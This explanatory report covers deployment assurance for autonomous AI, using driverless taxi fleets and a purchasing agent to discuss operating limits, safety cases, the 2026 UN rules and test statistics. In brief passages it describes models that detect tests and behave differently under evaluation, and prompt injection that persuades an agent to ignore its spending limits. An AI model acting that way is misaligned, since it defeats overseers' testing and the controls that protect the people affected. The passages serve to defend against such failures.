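# Monitoring and Deployment Assurance for AI Systems That Act in the Physical World and in Markets

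## What has to be assured when AI acts on machines and money

An autonomous AI system is software that uses a learned model to choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Some of these systems control machines, such as driverless taxis. Others move money by placing trades, issuing refunds or buying supplies. An AI agent is an autonomous AI system built on a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. It acts through software tools, such as a payment service or a robot's controls.

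Deployment assurance is the argument, evidence and continuing checks that justify letting an AI system operate in a stated use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* applies the term "assurance", which comes from accounting, to the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The stated use matters because a company will struggle to show that a driverless car is safe in general, but may be able to show that it is safe on certain streets, up to a certain speed, in certain weather. A system's operating limits are the stated conditions, places, permissions and amounts within which it may act. A safety case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe within those limits.

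### Capability, safety in use, and safety today

The question "is it safe?" combines three questions that each need their own evidence: what a model can do, whether a system is safe in a given use, and whether it is still safe today.

Benchmarks and trials show what a model can do, but a good score is weaker assurance than it seems. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, point out that if an agent completes each task with probability p and its errors are independent, it completes k tasks in a row with probability pᵏ. An agent that gets 99% of orders right therefore has about a 37% chance of placing a hundred orders without a mistake. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can also tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, so good behaviour in a test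 may not carry over.

Whether a system is safe in a given use depends on everything around the model. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding on deployments, treats the "configured system" as the thing to judge: the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. A language model that does well on a benchmark becomes a different proposition once someone gives it a tool that moves money, feeds it untrusted text and relies on an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. Srivastava also separates failure from harm, since a control can catch an error before it hurts anyone. For one kind of failure, the expected loss per action is

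P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm.

As an invented example, a purchasing agent gets one order in 200 wrong, its controls catch nine in ten of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $4,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.005 × 0.1 × $4,000, or $2 an order. Ordinary testing can estimate the error rate. Estimating the share of errors that the controls miss requires forcing failures and checking whether the controls catch them, and estimating the average loss requires evidence about consequences. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, through misuse or because the system does what its owner intended. Srivastava presents it as a way of organising evidence, and nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions. Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for putting agents to work in organisations, an assurance requirement must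 specify the claim, test method, acceptance criterion, population, workload, version and treatment of uncertainty. This detail is needed because a single accuracy score can conceal a small number of errors that nobody would accept.

The version matters because the system will change. Manufacturers freeze aircraft software after certification, whereas AI systems keep changing through retraining, new data, new tools and sometimes model updates that the system's owner does not control. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this as one reason why traditional safety engineering does not transfer directly to AI. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) proposes one response, a form of continuous assurance in which a company maps what an agent depends on and writes down the minimum conditions for calling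 it operational. The company then reruns the checks on a schedule and after any relevant change, and sends the results to a responsible owner. These checks catch problems such as a broken tool or a stale data source, but they do not prove that the agent's decisions are right.

The three answers can differ for a single fleet. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says that over more than 270 million miles to June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard". Three cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. An average over all roads could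 not show whether the cars were safe on freeways with roadworks. Past miles also do not establish how the cars drive now. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the record.

### What changes when software acts

Some actions are irreversible. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but Zhu and Cai note that the physical world has no general equivalent. Financial actions can sometimes be reversed. A company can return most goods and dispute some payments, but a non-refundable purchase is final. Irreversible actions have to be checked before they happen, so the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends stricter limits on them.

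AI systems can also act faster than people can review their actions. No reviewer could approve each steering adjustment a self-driving taxi makes. An agent placing orders is slower, but it can still place more than a person can read carefully. The World Economic Forum says that reviewers' attention fades, that they start deferring to the machine, and that some lack the expertise to judge what they are approving. It advises saving human review for actions with serious consequences and setting time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed. If an agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, Zhu and Cai call that notification rather than control.

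Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but the taxi can also endanger people who never agreed to the risk, such as road workers behind a line of cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. The company says that none involved a collision or an injury. Users' consent does not protect bystanders, and Zhu and Cai argue that bystanders need their own ways to receive notice, contest what happened and obtain a remedy.

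Finally, copies of one model can fail together. The cars in a fleet share software, whereas human drivers make mistakes one at a time and for different reasons. When a storm flooded streets in San Francisco in November, several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, and the company paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, the formal notices that US vehicle law requires for a safety defect. Each appeared to cover all 4,488 of its cars, and Rivers reports that one still lacked a final remedy.

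An average loss can also hide the risk of many errors happening at once. At 100,000 orders a year, the invented purchasing agent above makes 50 uncaught errors and loses $200,000. If the errors are spread over the year, staff see about one a week and can learn from each. If a faulty update causes all 50 in one afternoon, the average loss is still $2 an order, but the company has a crisis. A flaw in one model can affect every agent a company has built on it, and when trading firms rely on similar models, a shared flaw can affect a whole market. Using a second copy of the model as a checker offers limited protection, because the copies share training data and prompts and are therefore likely to make the same errors.

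### Two systems, from input to effect

One example is a driverless taxi fleet in a single city. A passenger enters a destination in an app, and the car's sensors scan the street. Machine-learning software identifies vehicles, people and cones, predicts how they will move and chooses a path. A controller then steers and brakes the car to follow that path.

Each of these steps can have a check. Before the trip, the dispatch software can reject a destination outside the operating limits. On the road, a monitor (a person, rule or model that watches a running system and can raise an alarm or block an action) can detect that two sensors disagree. Before the car follows a chosen path, a simple separate rule can block the path if it crosses a row of cones. If the trouble persists, the car can switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour that aims for a safe stop. A safe stop is a stable, low-risk condition,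 such as standing at the kerb out of traffic. Remote assistance, people at a distance who advise or redirect the car without driving it, can then help it continue. California has added a check from outside the company, which lets emergency officials mark off an area electronically and have the operator direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

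A manufacturer's purchasing agent, for example, receives stock counts, catalogues and messages from suppliers. Its language model infers that bearings are running low, compares offers and fills in a request to the payment service with the supplier, item, quantity and price. The service pays, and a truck delivers the order some days later.

The company needs to check the agent's inputs because a supplier's message or web page can contain text written to redirect the model, an attack known as prompt injection. The most useful check, though, comes between the request and the payment. If the payment service enforces a $10,000 limit in its own code, it refuses a larger order whatever the model produces. The same limit written only in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the model might misread it or an attacker might persuade the model to ignore it. Zhu and Cai warn that a series of individually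 permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. Twenty orders of $9,000 would each pass, so the service also needs a limit on the daily total. After the purchase, staff can match payments against invoices and deliveries instead of relying on the agent's own account of what it bought.

### Four questions in place of one level

A single "level of autonomy" is a poor way to compare the taxi and the purchasing agent. Zhu and Cai reject any single level for physical systems because one laboratory system may plan novel experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another runs day and night on a fixed procedure. The World Economic Forum makes a related distinction between autonomy, the degree to which an agent works out for itself how to pursue an objective, and authority, the permissions it holds, and an agent can have much more of one than the other.

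It is more useful to ask four questions: who sets the goal, who turns it into actions, what enforces the limits, and who is responsible for the result. In the taxi, the passenger sets the destination and the company's software chooses every manoeuvre. The dispatch software, the car's own controls and the state permit enforce the limits. The company is responsible for the result, and under California's new rules police can cite it for a car's traffic violation. For the purchasing agent, a manager sets the goal, perhaps as loosely as "keep the line supplied", and the agent decides what to buy, from whom and when. The payment service enforces the limits. Who is responsible for a bad order depends on whether the company named anyone beforehand. The taxi has a much harder task, but its goal is narrow. The agent mostly fills in forms, but its behaviour could be harder to limit if its goal is vague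 and its payment rights are broad.

### Who holds which duty

| Party | Main duty | Taxi fleet | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model, disclose its known limits, announce changes | Taxi company | AI company selling access to a model |
| System builder | Connect the model to tools, build in limits and logs, test the whole | Taxi company and its vehicle supplier | Software vendor or in-house engineers |
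| Operator | Choose the use, watch the running system, stop it, answer for results | Taxi company | The manufacturer |
| Regulator | Set rules, collect reports, restrict or withdraw permission | State and federal agencies | Whoever enforces general commercial and payments law |
| Independent evaluator | Test the system or examine its safety case from outside, with whatever access it can get | Outside safety assessor | Auditor or security tester |

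In the taxi fleet, one company holds most of the first three duties, so it has few others to blame. Oversight, however, is divided between regulators. The DMV approves where Waymo may drive, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reviews its plan for passenger safety. After the DMV approved driverless service in more of Northern and Southern California, Waymo also sought the CPUC's approval for an updated passenger safety plan, according to a CPUC disposition letter (2026). The hazard to road workers falls to the DMV because they are not passengers. The DMV updated its rules on 28 April 2026, and a California State Assembly background paper (2026) calls the update the most significant change since 2018. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says the new rules set standards for remote operations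 staff and broaden data reporting.

With the purchasing agent, a duty can be overlooked at more points. The developer updates its model without knowing that this agent exists, the vendor has tested the old version, and the manufacturer sees orders going out as usual and has no reason to ask. To prevent this, the World Economic Forum wants every deployment to have named owners for five decisions: defining the agent's scope, granting its authority, accepting the risk, supervising actions with serious consequences, and approving changes. Naming owners within one company does not help when its agent deals with a supplier's agent that has different spending limits and approval rules, and the playbook offers no general way to resolve those differences. Regulation also has gaps. US agencies replaced their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, and Srivastava notes that the new text does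 not cover generative or agentic AI.

Researchers, AI developers and government bodies who met for a scientific exchange in Singapore in May 2026 found some common ground, and set out ten principles for AI agents in a companion report that July. Three concern design. Least privilege gives an agent only the permissions its current task needs, traceable identity lets others tell which agent acted and on whose authority, and auditability lets them reconstruct what it did. Validated deployment makes release depend on tests suited to the agent's autonomy and setting, adversarial resilience means the agent can withstand and recover from attack, and multi-agent stability covers failures that arise only when agents interact. Once the agent is running, runtime assurance checks that it still behaves as it did at approval, and interruptibility lets people pause, redirect, stop or reverse it by means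 it cannot tamper with. Legibility makes its decisions understandable to operators and to the people they affect, and human oversight has people make decisions at defined points, according to risk and reversibility. Practice is much less mature for interacting agents than for permissions. The principles deal with agents that malfunction, are misused or are compromised, but not with an agent that works exactly as built towards the wrong goal. Meeting all ten would also not rule out harm that spreads to people with no part in the agent's operation.

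## Setting the limits of use and writing the safety argument

Deployment assurance starts with a description of the use, because every later step refers back to it. A driverless taxi company might write that forty cars carry paying passengers around one city's central districts, day and night, with nobody in the driving seat and remote assistance staff on duty. "A driverless taxi service" would be too vague to assess. The description also gives the software version and lists the people the cars could hurt, including cyclists and road crews. The company then sets the operating limits, lists the hazards, assigns a safeguard to each one and writes down the risk that remains. If no safeguard controls a hazard well enough, the company has to narrow the limits and look at the hazards again.

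### Limits on place and conditions

Vehicle rules call a car's operating limits its operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the UN's draft rules on automated driving, lists what a manufacturer has to describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic, and other road users.

A company should be able to say where each limit comes from. Suppose its cars reliably recognise a line of cones from 60 metres away. A car travelling at speed v, which takes t seconds to react and then slows at a steady rate a, stops within a distance of

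d = vt + v²/2a.

A car doing 45 mph needs all 60 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If rain cuts the braking to 2.5, the highest safe speed falls to about 36 mph. The company could therefore set a single limit of 35 mph for wet and dry streets. At 65 mph on a dry freeway, the car would need about 120 metres, so the company would have to show that its cars recognise cones from twice as far, or keep the cars off freeways. These figures are invented, and a real calculation would add a margin, but they show how a company can derive a speed limit from a measured ability.

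The system also has to be able to detect when it reaches a limit. A geographic boundary is easy to enforce because a car can compare its position with a map. A ban on driving in heavy rain requires a way to measure rain, a threshold, and a plan for cars that are carrying passengers when a storm begins. Excluding roadworks is harder still, because crews put out cones overnight and a car has to recognise a closed lane to stay out of it.

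For a robot arm that works beside people, the main limits are on force, speed and reach. A moving arm's kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Like the purchasing agent's payment cap, these limits belong outside the learned model, here in the motor controller.

### Limits on authority

The manufacturer's purchasing agent needs limits on how it spends money. Its own account can hold only a month's budget, so that an error can't cost more than the balance. The payment service can cap each order and the daily total, and restrict payments to approved suppliers. That restriction should cover bank details as well as names, because a criminal could otherwise pose as a real supplier and email the agent a new account number, a fraud that already works on human clerks.

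The company might also let the agent place only orders the company can cancel, and have a person place the rest. Whether the company can cancel an order depends on how often its staff review orders, as well as on the supplier's terms. If the supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours and staff review orders once a week, the company cannot in practice cancel them. The agent must also not have permission to change its own limits.

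Limits like these give testers something definite to check. A tester can try to make the purchasing agent pay an unapproved account and see whether the payment service refuses. It is much harder to test whether the agent buys sensibly from approved suppliers. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on checking AI agents, points out that goals such as "use tools safely" are incomplete and depend on context, so an ordinary software test cannot settle whether an agent has met them. The review recommends explicit contracts that bound the agent's autonomy, constraints that apply while it runs, and tests built around realistic scenarios.

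### From hazards to the risk that remains

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm. A taxi driving through a closed lane is a hazard even if no worker is there that night. To find hazards, engineers can use systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. For each action the system controls, they ask how harm could result if the system omits it, performs it in the wrong circumstances, mistimes it, or stops it too late or too soon. For the action "move out of the closed lane", the taxi might stay in the lane, swerve away from cones when no lane is closed, move over too late, or stop halfway across. Asking the same questions about a purchasing agent shows that it can do damage by failing to order, which a list of bad purchases would leave out.

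| Hazard | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi enters a closed lane | Software detects the cones, and a separate rule blocks any path across them | Fallen cones, unusual layouts |
| Rain passes the limit during a trip | Car measures the rain, slows down and makes a safe stop | Sudden storms, streets with nowhere to stop |
| Stopped taxi blocks an ambulance | Remote assistance staff direct it out of the way | Loss of the phone network, many cars stuck at once |
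| Agent pays a criminal | Payment service accepts only approved bank details | Fraud by an approved supplier |
| Agent orders too few parts | Separate alarm warns staff of low stock | Wrong stock counts that mislead both the agent and the alarm |

The two safeguards in the first row are not independent if the blocking rule gets the cones' locations from the same software that detects them, because one blind spot would make both fail. The company has to trace what each safeguard depends on before it counts them as separate. The last column needs the same care because it records what the company is asking passengers and bystanders to tolerate. Someone with the authority to refuse should decide whether that is acceptable.

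### Building a safety case

The safety case has to show that the safeguards work, which a list of hazards and safeguards cannot do. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), written for the UK Department for Transport, proposes that developers submit a report with evidence on the vehicles and how they operate, the safety analysis, the tests, and the company's safety management. The developers' report would also have to include an argument that this evidence, taken together, is complete enough to support the claims.

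A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is a test result, record or analysis that is relevant to the claim, and the argument explains why the evidence supports it. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on but does not prove. Engineers usually arrange claims in a tree, with one broad claim at the top and narrower claims beneath it.

The top claim for the taxi fleet could be that the service poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on the road while it stays within its operating limits. The claim should cover the service as well as the car, since passengers also depend on cleaning, maintenance and remote assistance. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, a group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, models personal transport as a service with its own structure of claims. Three claims could support the top one: the cars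 stay within their limits, they control each listed hazard within those limits, and the company notices and corrects its mistakes. The claim that the car detects a closed lane would support the second of these.

| Part | The closed-lane claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its operating limits, the car detects a lane closed by cones, barrels or barriers at least 60 metres before the closure |
| Argument | At 35 mph the car can stop within 57 metres even in the wet, so detection at 60 metres gives it time to stop. The tests cover every layout the city's crews use, in all permitted light and weather |
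| Evidence | Recordings of real closures that engineers kept out of the training data; track tests with missing and fallen cones; simulations that engineers have compared with the track tests; tests with a dirty camera |
| Assumptions | Crews follow the city's layouts; wet braking reaches 2.5 metres per second squared; the cars run the version that engineers tested |
| Refuting observation | A car within its limits comes closer than 60 metres to a closure without having detected it |

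The number in the claim makes it easier to test. A single late detection refutes the claim in the table, whereas almost no observation would refute "The car detects closed lanes well". The company might prefer to claim that its cars detect 99.9% of closures in time. One failure would not refute that, so the company would need statistical evidence about how often failures happen.

To stay out of a closure, a car must detect it, its software must choose a path around it, and its controller must follow that path. Each step needs its own claim. The closed-lane incidents in Waymo's recall documents would refute a claim that the cars stay out, but engineers would need the cars' logs to tell whether detection or planning had failed. Proving the claim for each step would not prove that the complete car stays out. Mirto and colleagues note that failures in AI agents often arise from the way parts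 work together. Similarly, a car could detect the cones on time, but its planner could then take an extra second to choose between two paths. The safety argument therefore also needs tests of the complete car.

Some newer cars use one "end-to-end" model for the entire driving task, so there may be no separate detection step to examine. The company then has to rely more on how the car behaves near closures. A Japanese paper from October 2026, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), warns that it is hard to tell how such models reach decisions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan wants regulators to consider whether these systems need their own requirements.

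### What the 2026 UN rules require

The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 treaty. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members also include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

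Both sets centre on the safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, which consists of the responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control risks from development until the cars leave service. Sidley reports that the January draft called for periodic independent audits of that system, internal and external. Later changes were largely editorial, though GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also records changes to the provisions on fallbacks and data recording.

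The manufacturer must test its cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its test methods are credible. For a simulation, it must show how closely the results match reality and where they stop being reliable. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to revise its list of hazards. Each car also needs a recorder that stores safety data and protects it from tampering.

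The rules contain few numbers. Sidley quotes one requirement from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The overall standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but no test defines that driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, proposed guidance asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard and does not presume that any one method is better than the others. One company could compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, another could model how a careful driver would respond to particular situations, and they could reach different conclusions about the same car.

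Neither set of rules takes full effect at once. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said they were expected to enter into force in about a month, but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for Regulation 185. The notice, dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 already exists as an international text, but each country decides through its own process how much to adopt, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. China's representative said at a January meeting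 that the country is preparing national rules that add more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The guidance that explains the rules is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date, and the guidance will add no new obligations. Regulators are still correcting the rules too. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment instructions, and that some assessment instructions had no matching requirement. An authority could therefore know what a manufacturer must achieve but have no agreed way to check it.

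### Fixed tests and an earlier standard

By contrast, federal law requires US vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so they typically set a test and a threshold. A manufacturer knows in advance what counts as passing, and a regulator can buy the same model and repeat the test. Neither has that certainty when the safety case depends on an argument about "unreasonable risk."

A fixed test covers only the situations its writers thought of. A car could pass a test with ten upright cones and fail on a street where the wind has knocked three over. If the test never changes, engineers can also tune the car to pass it without making it better at recognising roadworks. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) advised against prescriptive approval for low-speed automated vehicles because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method of assuring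 it.

A regulator can combine fixed tests with a safety case. In comments on the UN draft, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, reports that 59% of American adults strongly support a "vision test" for driverless cars and another 20% somewhat support one. Such a test would check that a car detects vehicles, people and objects at least as well as a human driver does. A regulator could make it a minimum requirement and ask for a safety case to cover the situations it leaves out. Consumer Reports also wants existing vehicle standards to stay in force, so that no company can use a claim of overall safety to excuse failing one of them.

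The idea of a safety case for driverless vehicles predates the UN rules. The US standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, in 2020, with the engineer Philip Koopman as its main author. Developers who follow it must write a safety case, but it sets no pass mark for driving and does not prescribe a particular technology. It contains long lists of hazards, mistakes and forgotten conditions that developers must consider, and they must explain why they left any item out. These lists help a reviewer notice what is missing, which is difficult when a company chooses its own headings. The standard also calls for independent assessment and measurements that test the safety case after deployment. UL 4600 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, whereas a manufacturer seeking approval under Regulation 185 will have to satisfy a public authority.

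US regulators may move further in this direction. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and work zones among the possible chapters. The public comment period is open until at least July 2027.

### When the conclusion comes first

A company usually writes its safety case after spending years and a great deal of money on the system. By then it has decided that it wants to deploy, and it can pick the claims, tests and evidence that support deployment. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Leveson argued more broadly in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and would learn more by trying to show that it is unsafe.

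In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave found in his official 2009 review that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

One remedy is to record in the safety case any reason a claim might be false, which engineers call a defeater. For the closed-lane claim, a reviewer might write that a truck ahead could hide the cones until the car is 30 metres away. The company then has to produce evidence against the doubt, make the car keep further back from trucks, narrow the claim, or leave the doubt open for whoever approves the deployment to see. This makes it harder to hide a problem someone has noticed, but does little about unnoticed ones. A company can also fill the record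 with easy doubts and answer them all.

Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the safety argument's conclusion. Consumer Reports suggests that the regulator direct an evaluation itself or require independent experts to verify the system. But appointing an outsider is not enough. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave found had failed to check the work properly. An outside reviewer needs access to the evidence, enough time and expertise to test it, and the freedom to reject the argument.

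The remaining remedy is to attach a measurable indicator to each claim and keep measuring after deployment. Some indicators count harm, such as crashes and injuries, while others count warning signs, such as near misses. In a European Commission paper from October 2026, researchers tested two possible warning signs on a US dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result is useful for human drivers following other cars, but it does not show that the same measure would predict crashes in a driverless fleet, and it has little bearing on closed lanes.

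The taxi company needs an indicator that matches its own claim, such as the share of closures that its cars detect only from less than 60 metres away. It should also decide before launch how it will respond to the results, because once failures have occurred it can always find a reason to discount them. It might investigate every late detection and, as soon as any car enters a closed lane, keep all its cars away from known roadworks.

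The company also has to know how many closures its cars pass. Consumer Reports makes the same point about crashes, whose number means little without the number of miles driven. Closures are difficult to count because a car that fails to detect one won't log it. If the company relies on the cars' own logs, its detection rate will be most overstated where the cars miss the most closures. It needs to check the logs against a separate list, such as the city's roadwork permits or closures that people have identified in a sample of video.

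## What tests and limited trials can prove before wide release

The taxi company claims that its cars detect 99.9% of lane closures in time, which allows for one failure in a thousand. Before the cars carry passengers, the company has to decide how many closures to test and what it can conclude if the cars detect all of them.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a car has the same probability p of missing each closure, and one result does not affect the next. It then passes n closures without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants to know how large p could be after a clean run. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the boundary lies where

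(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. The company therefore needs about 3,000 closures without a miss to support its 99.9% claim.

The bound means that a car with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. It is not an estimate of the car's failure rate, which may be far lower, and it does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe.

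A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a company with one miss would need about 4,700 closures instead of 3,000. The company also has to set the number of trials beforehand. A car that misses one closure in a thousand has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 in a row. If the company starts again after each failed attempt, the same car has a 40% chance of a clean run within ten attempts.

Deaths are so rare that a test fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, bases its calculation on the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the rule, dividing 3 by that rate gives the required distance, about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need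 about twelve and a half years to cover it. At the rate NHTSA estimated for 2024, 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement falls to 250 million miles. One death during testing would raise that distance to about 395 million miles, and two would raise it to about 525 million.

### Simulation, test tracks and recorded cases

Most miles contain nothing dangerous, so a company can learn faster by testing the dangerous moments directly. For any one hazard,

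failures per mile = encounters per mile × P(failure, given an encounter).

In an invented example, a taxi meets a road closure with fallen cones once every 10,000 miles and drives into one in every 1,000 such closures, or one failure every 10 million miles. On the road, the company would need 30 million miles without a failure to bound the rate at that level. In simulation, it would need 3,000 runs past fallen cones without a failure, provided that it knows how often cones fall over and the simulator is accurate.

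Running more simulations cannot make up for an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the simulator does not reproduce the glare of headlights on wet cones, and one real closure in a hundred has that glare. A car that misses every closure with glare fails at 1% of real closures, even if it has passed a million simulated ones.

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that a simulator is credible, and the most direct way is to run the same closure on a track and in the simulator. Engineers should compare the distance at which the car detects the cones, its path and its braking, because the car can pass both runs for different reasons. They should use closures that played no part in tuning the simulator, including some that the car barely handles. Reproducing a failure from the track is stronger evidence of a simulator's credibility than reproducing easy passes. Engineers also need to check the simulated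 drivers and road workers, because a car will look safe if they always get out of its way. They need to make the comparison in fog before relying on the simulator's results in fog.

Track tests use real tyres, sensors and rain, and let staff stage hazards that would be too dangerous on a street. But staff can stage only a limited number of runs, and they choose the layouts. Zhu and Cai treat physical experiments as good evidence that a system can work under stated conditions, but weak evidence about rare hazards, long unattended operation or different equipment. One successful demonstration does not show how often the system will succeed.

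Recordings of real events add situations that nobody would think to stage. Engineers can run new software on old sensor data, but the recorded traffic cannot react. If the new software brakes earlier, the truck behind carries on as before. Building a simulation from the recording can solve this. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crashes people have, but it cannot reveal crashes that people rarely have and software might, such as those caused by following a lane into a construction site.

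Staff can test the manufacturer's purchasing agent in similar steps. They can first give it last year's stock counts and offers and compare its choices with what the factory turned out to need. They can then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and proposes orders while people place the real ones. Shadow mode costs little and uses real conditions, but it doesn't show the effects of the agent's own actions, including how suppliers would respond to it.

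### Trials that are too alike, or unlike real use

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but repeated tests are often not independent. Suppose the taxis encounter 100 closures 30 times each. If a car that detects a particular closure once will always detect it, the company has 100 trials rather than 3,000, and its bound is 3% rather than 0.1%. Real cases fall between the two. When cars share software and drive the same streets in the same dry month, their additional miles provide less evidence than independent trials would.

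Counting tests is even harder with AI agents. Mirto and colleagues point out that an agent can take different steps from the same starting point, so one run is not enough to judge even a single case. A tester has to repeat each case to see how much the results vary, and also try many different cases, without counting repeats as new cases.

A trial may also use cases that are easier than those the system will meet, or simply different. Utah has let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the programme's first five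 months. The lower figure does not show that the system got worse, because treating an urgent complaint and renewing a long-term prescription are different tasks, but the first figure was a poor guide to the second. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) judged the evidence from before the launch to be limited. The 91% figure also has a weakness, because the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

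Models that can tell a test from real use create a harder problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A learned model could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model could recognise them all. The 3/n bound would then apply only to its behaviour under test. Testers can make recognition harder by using real inputs and by hiding whether the system's actions will take effect, as a good shadow trial does. They can also compare behaviour before and after release, but none of these methods proves that the model cannot tell a test from real use.

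### Utah's acne prescriptions

Because tests leave many questions unanswered, a company can release a system to a few people under close review and widen its use as evidence comes in. Delaying release can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled when to release driverless cars and found that releasing them once they were slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That finding applies only if the cars are already slightly safer, which a company has trouble proving before release.

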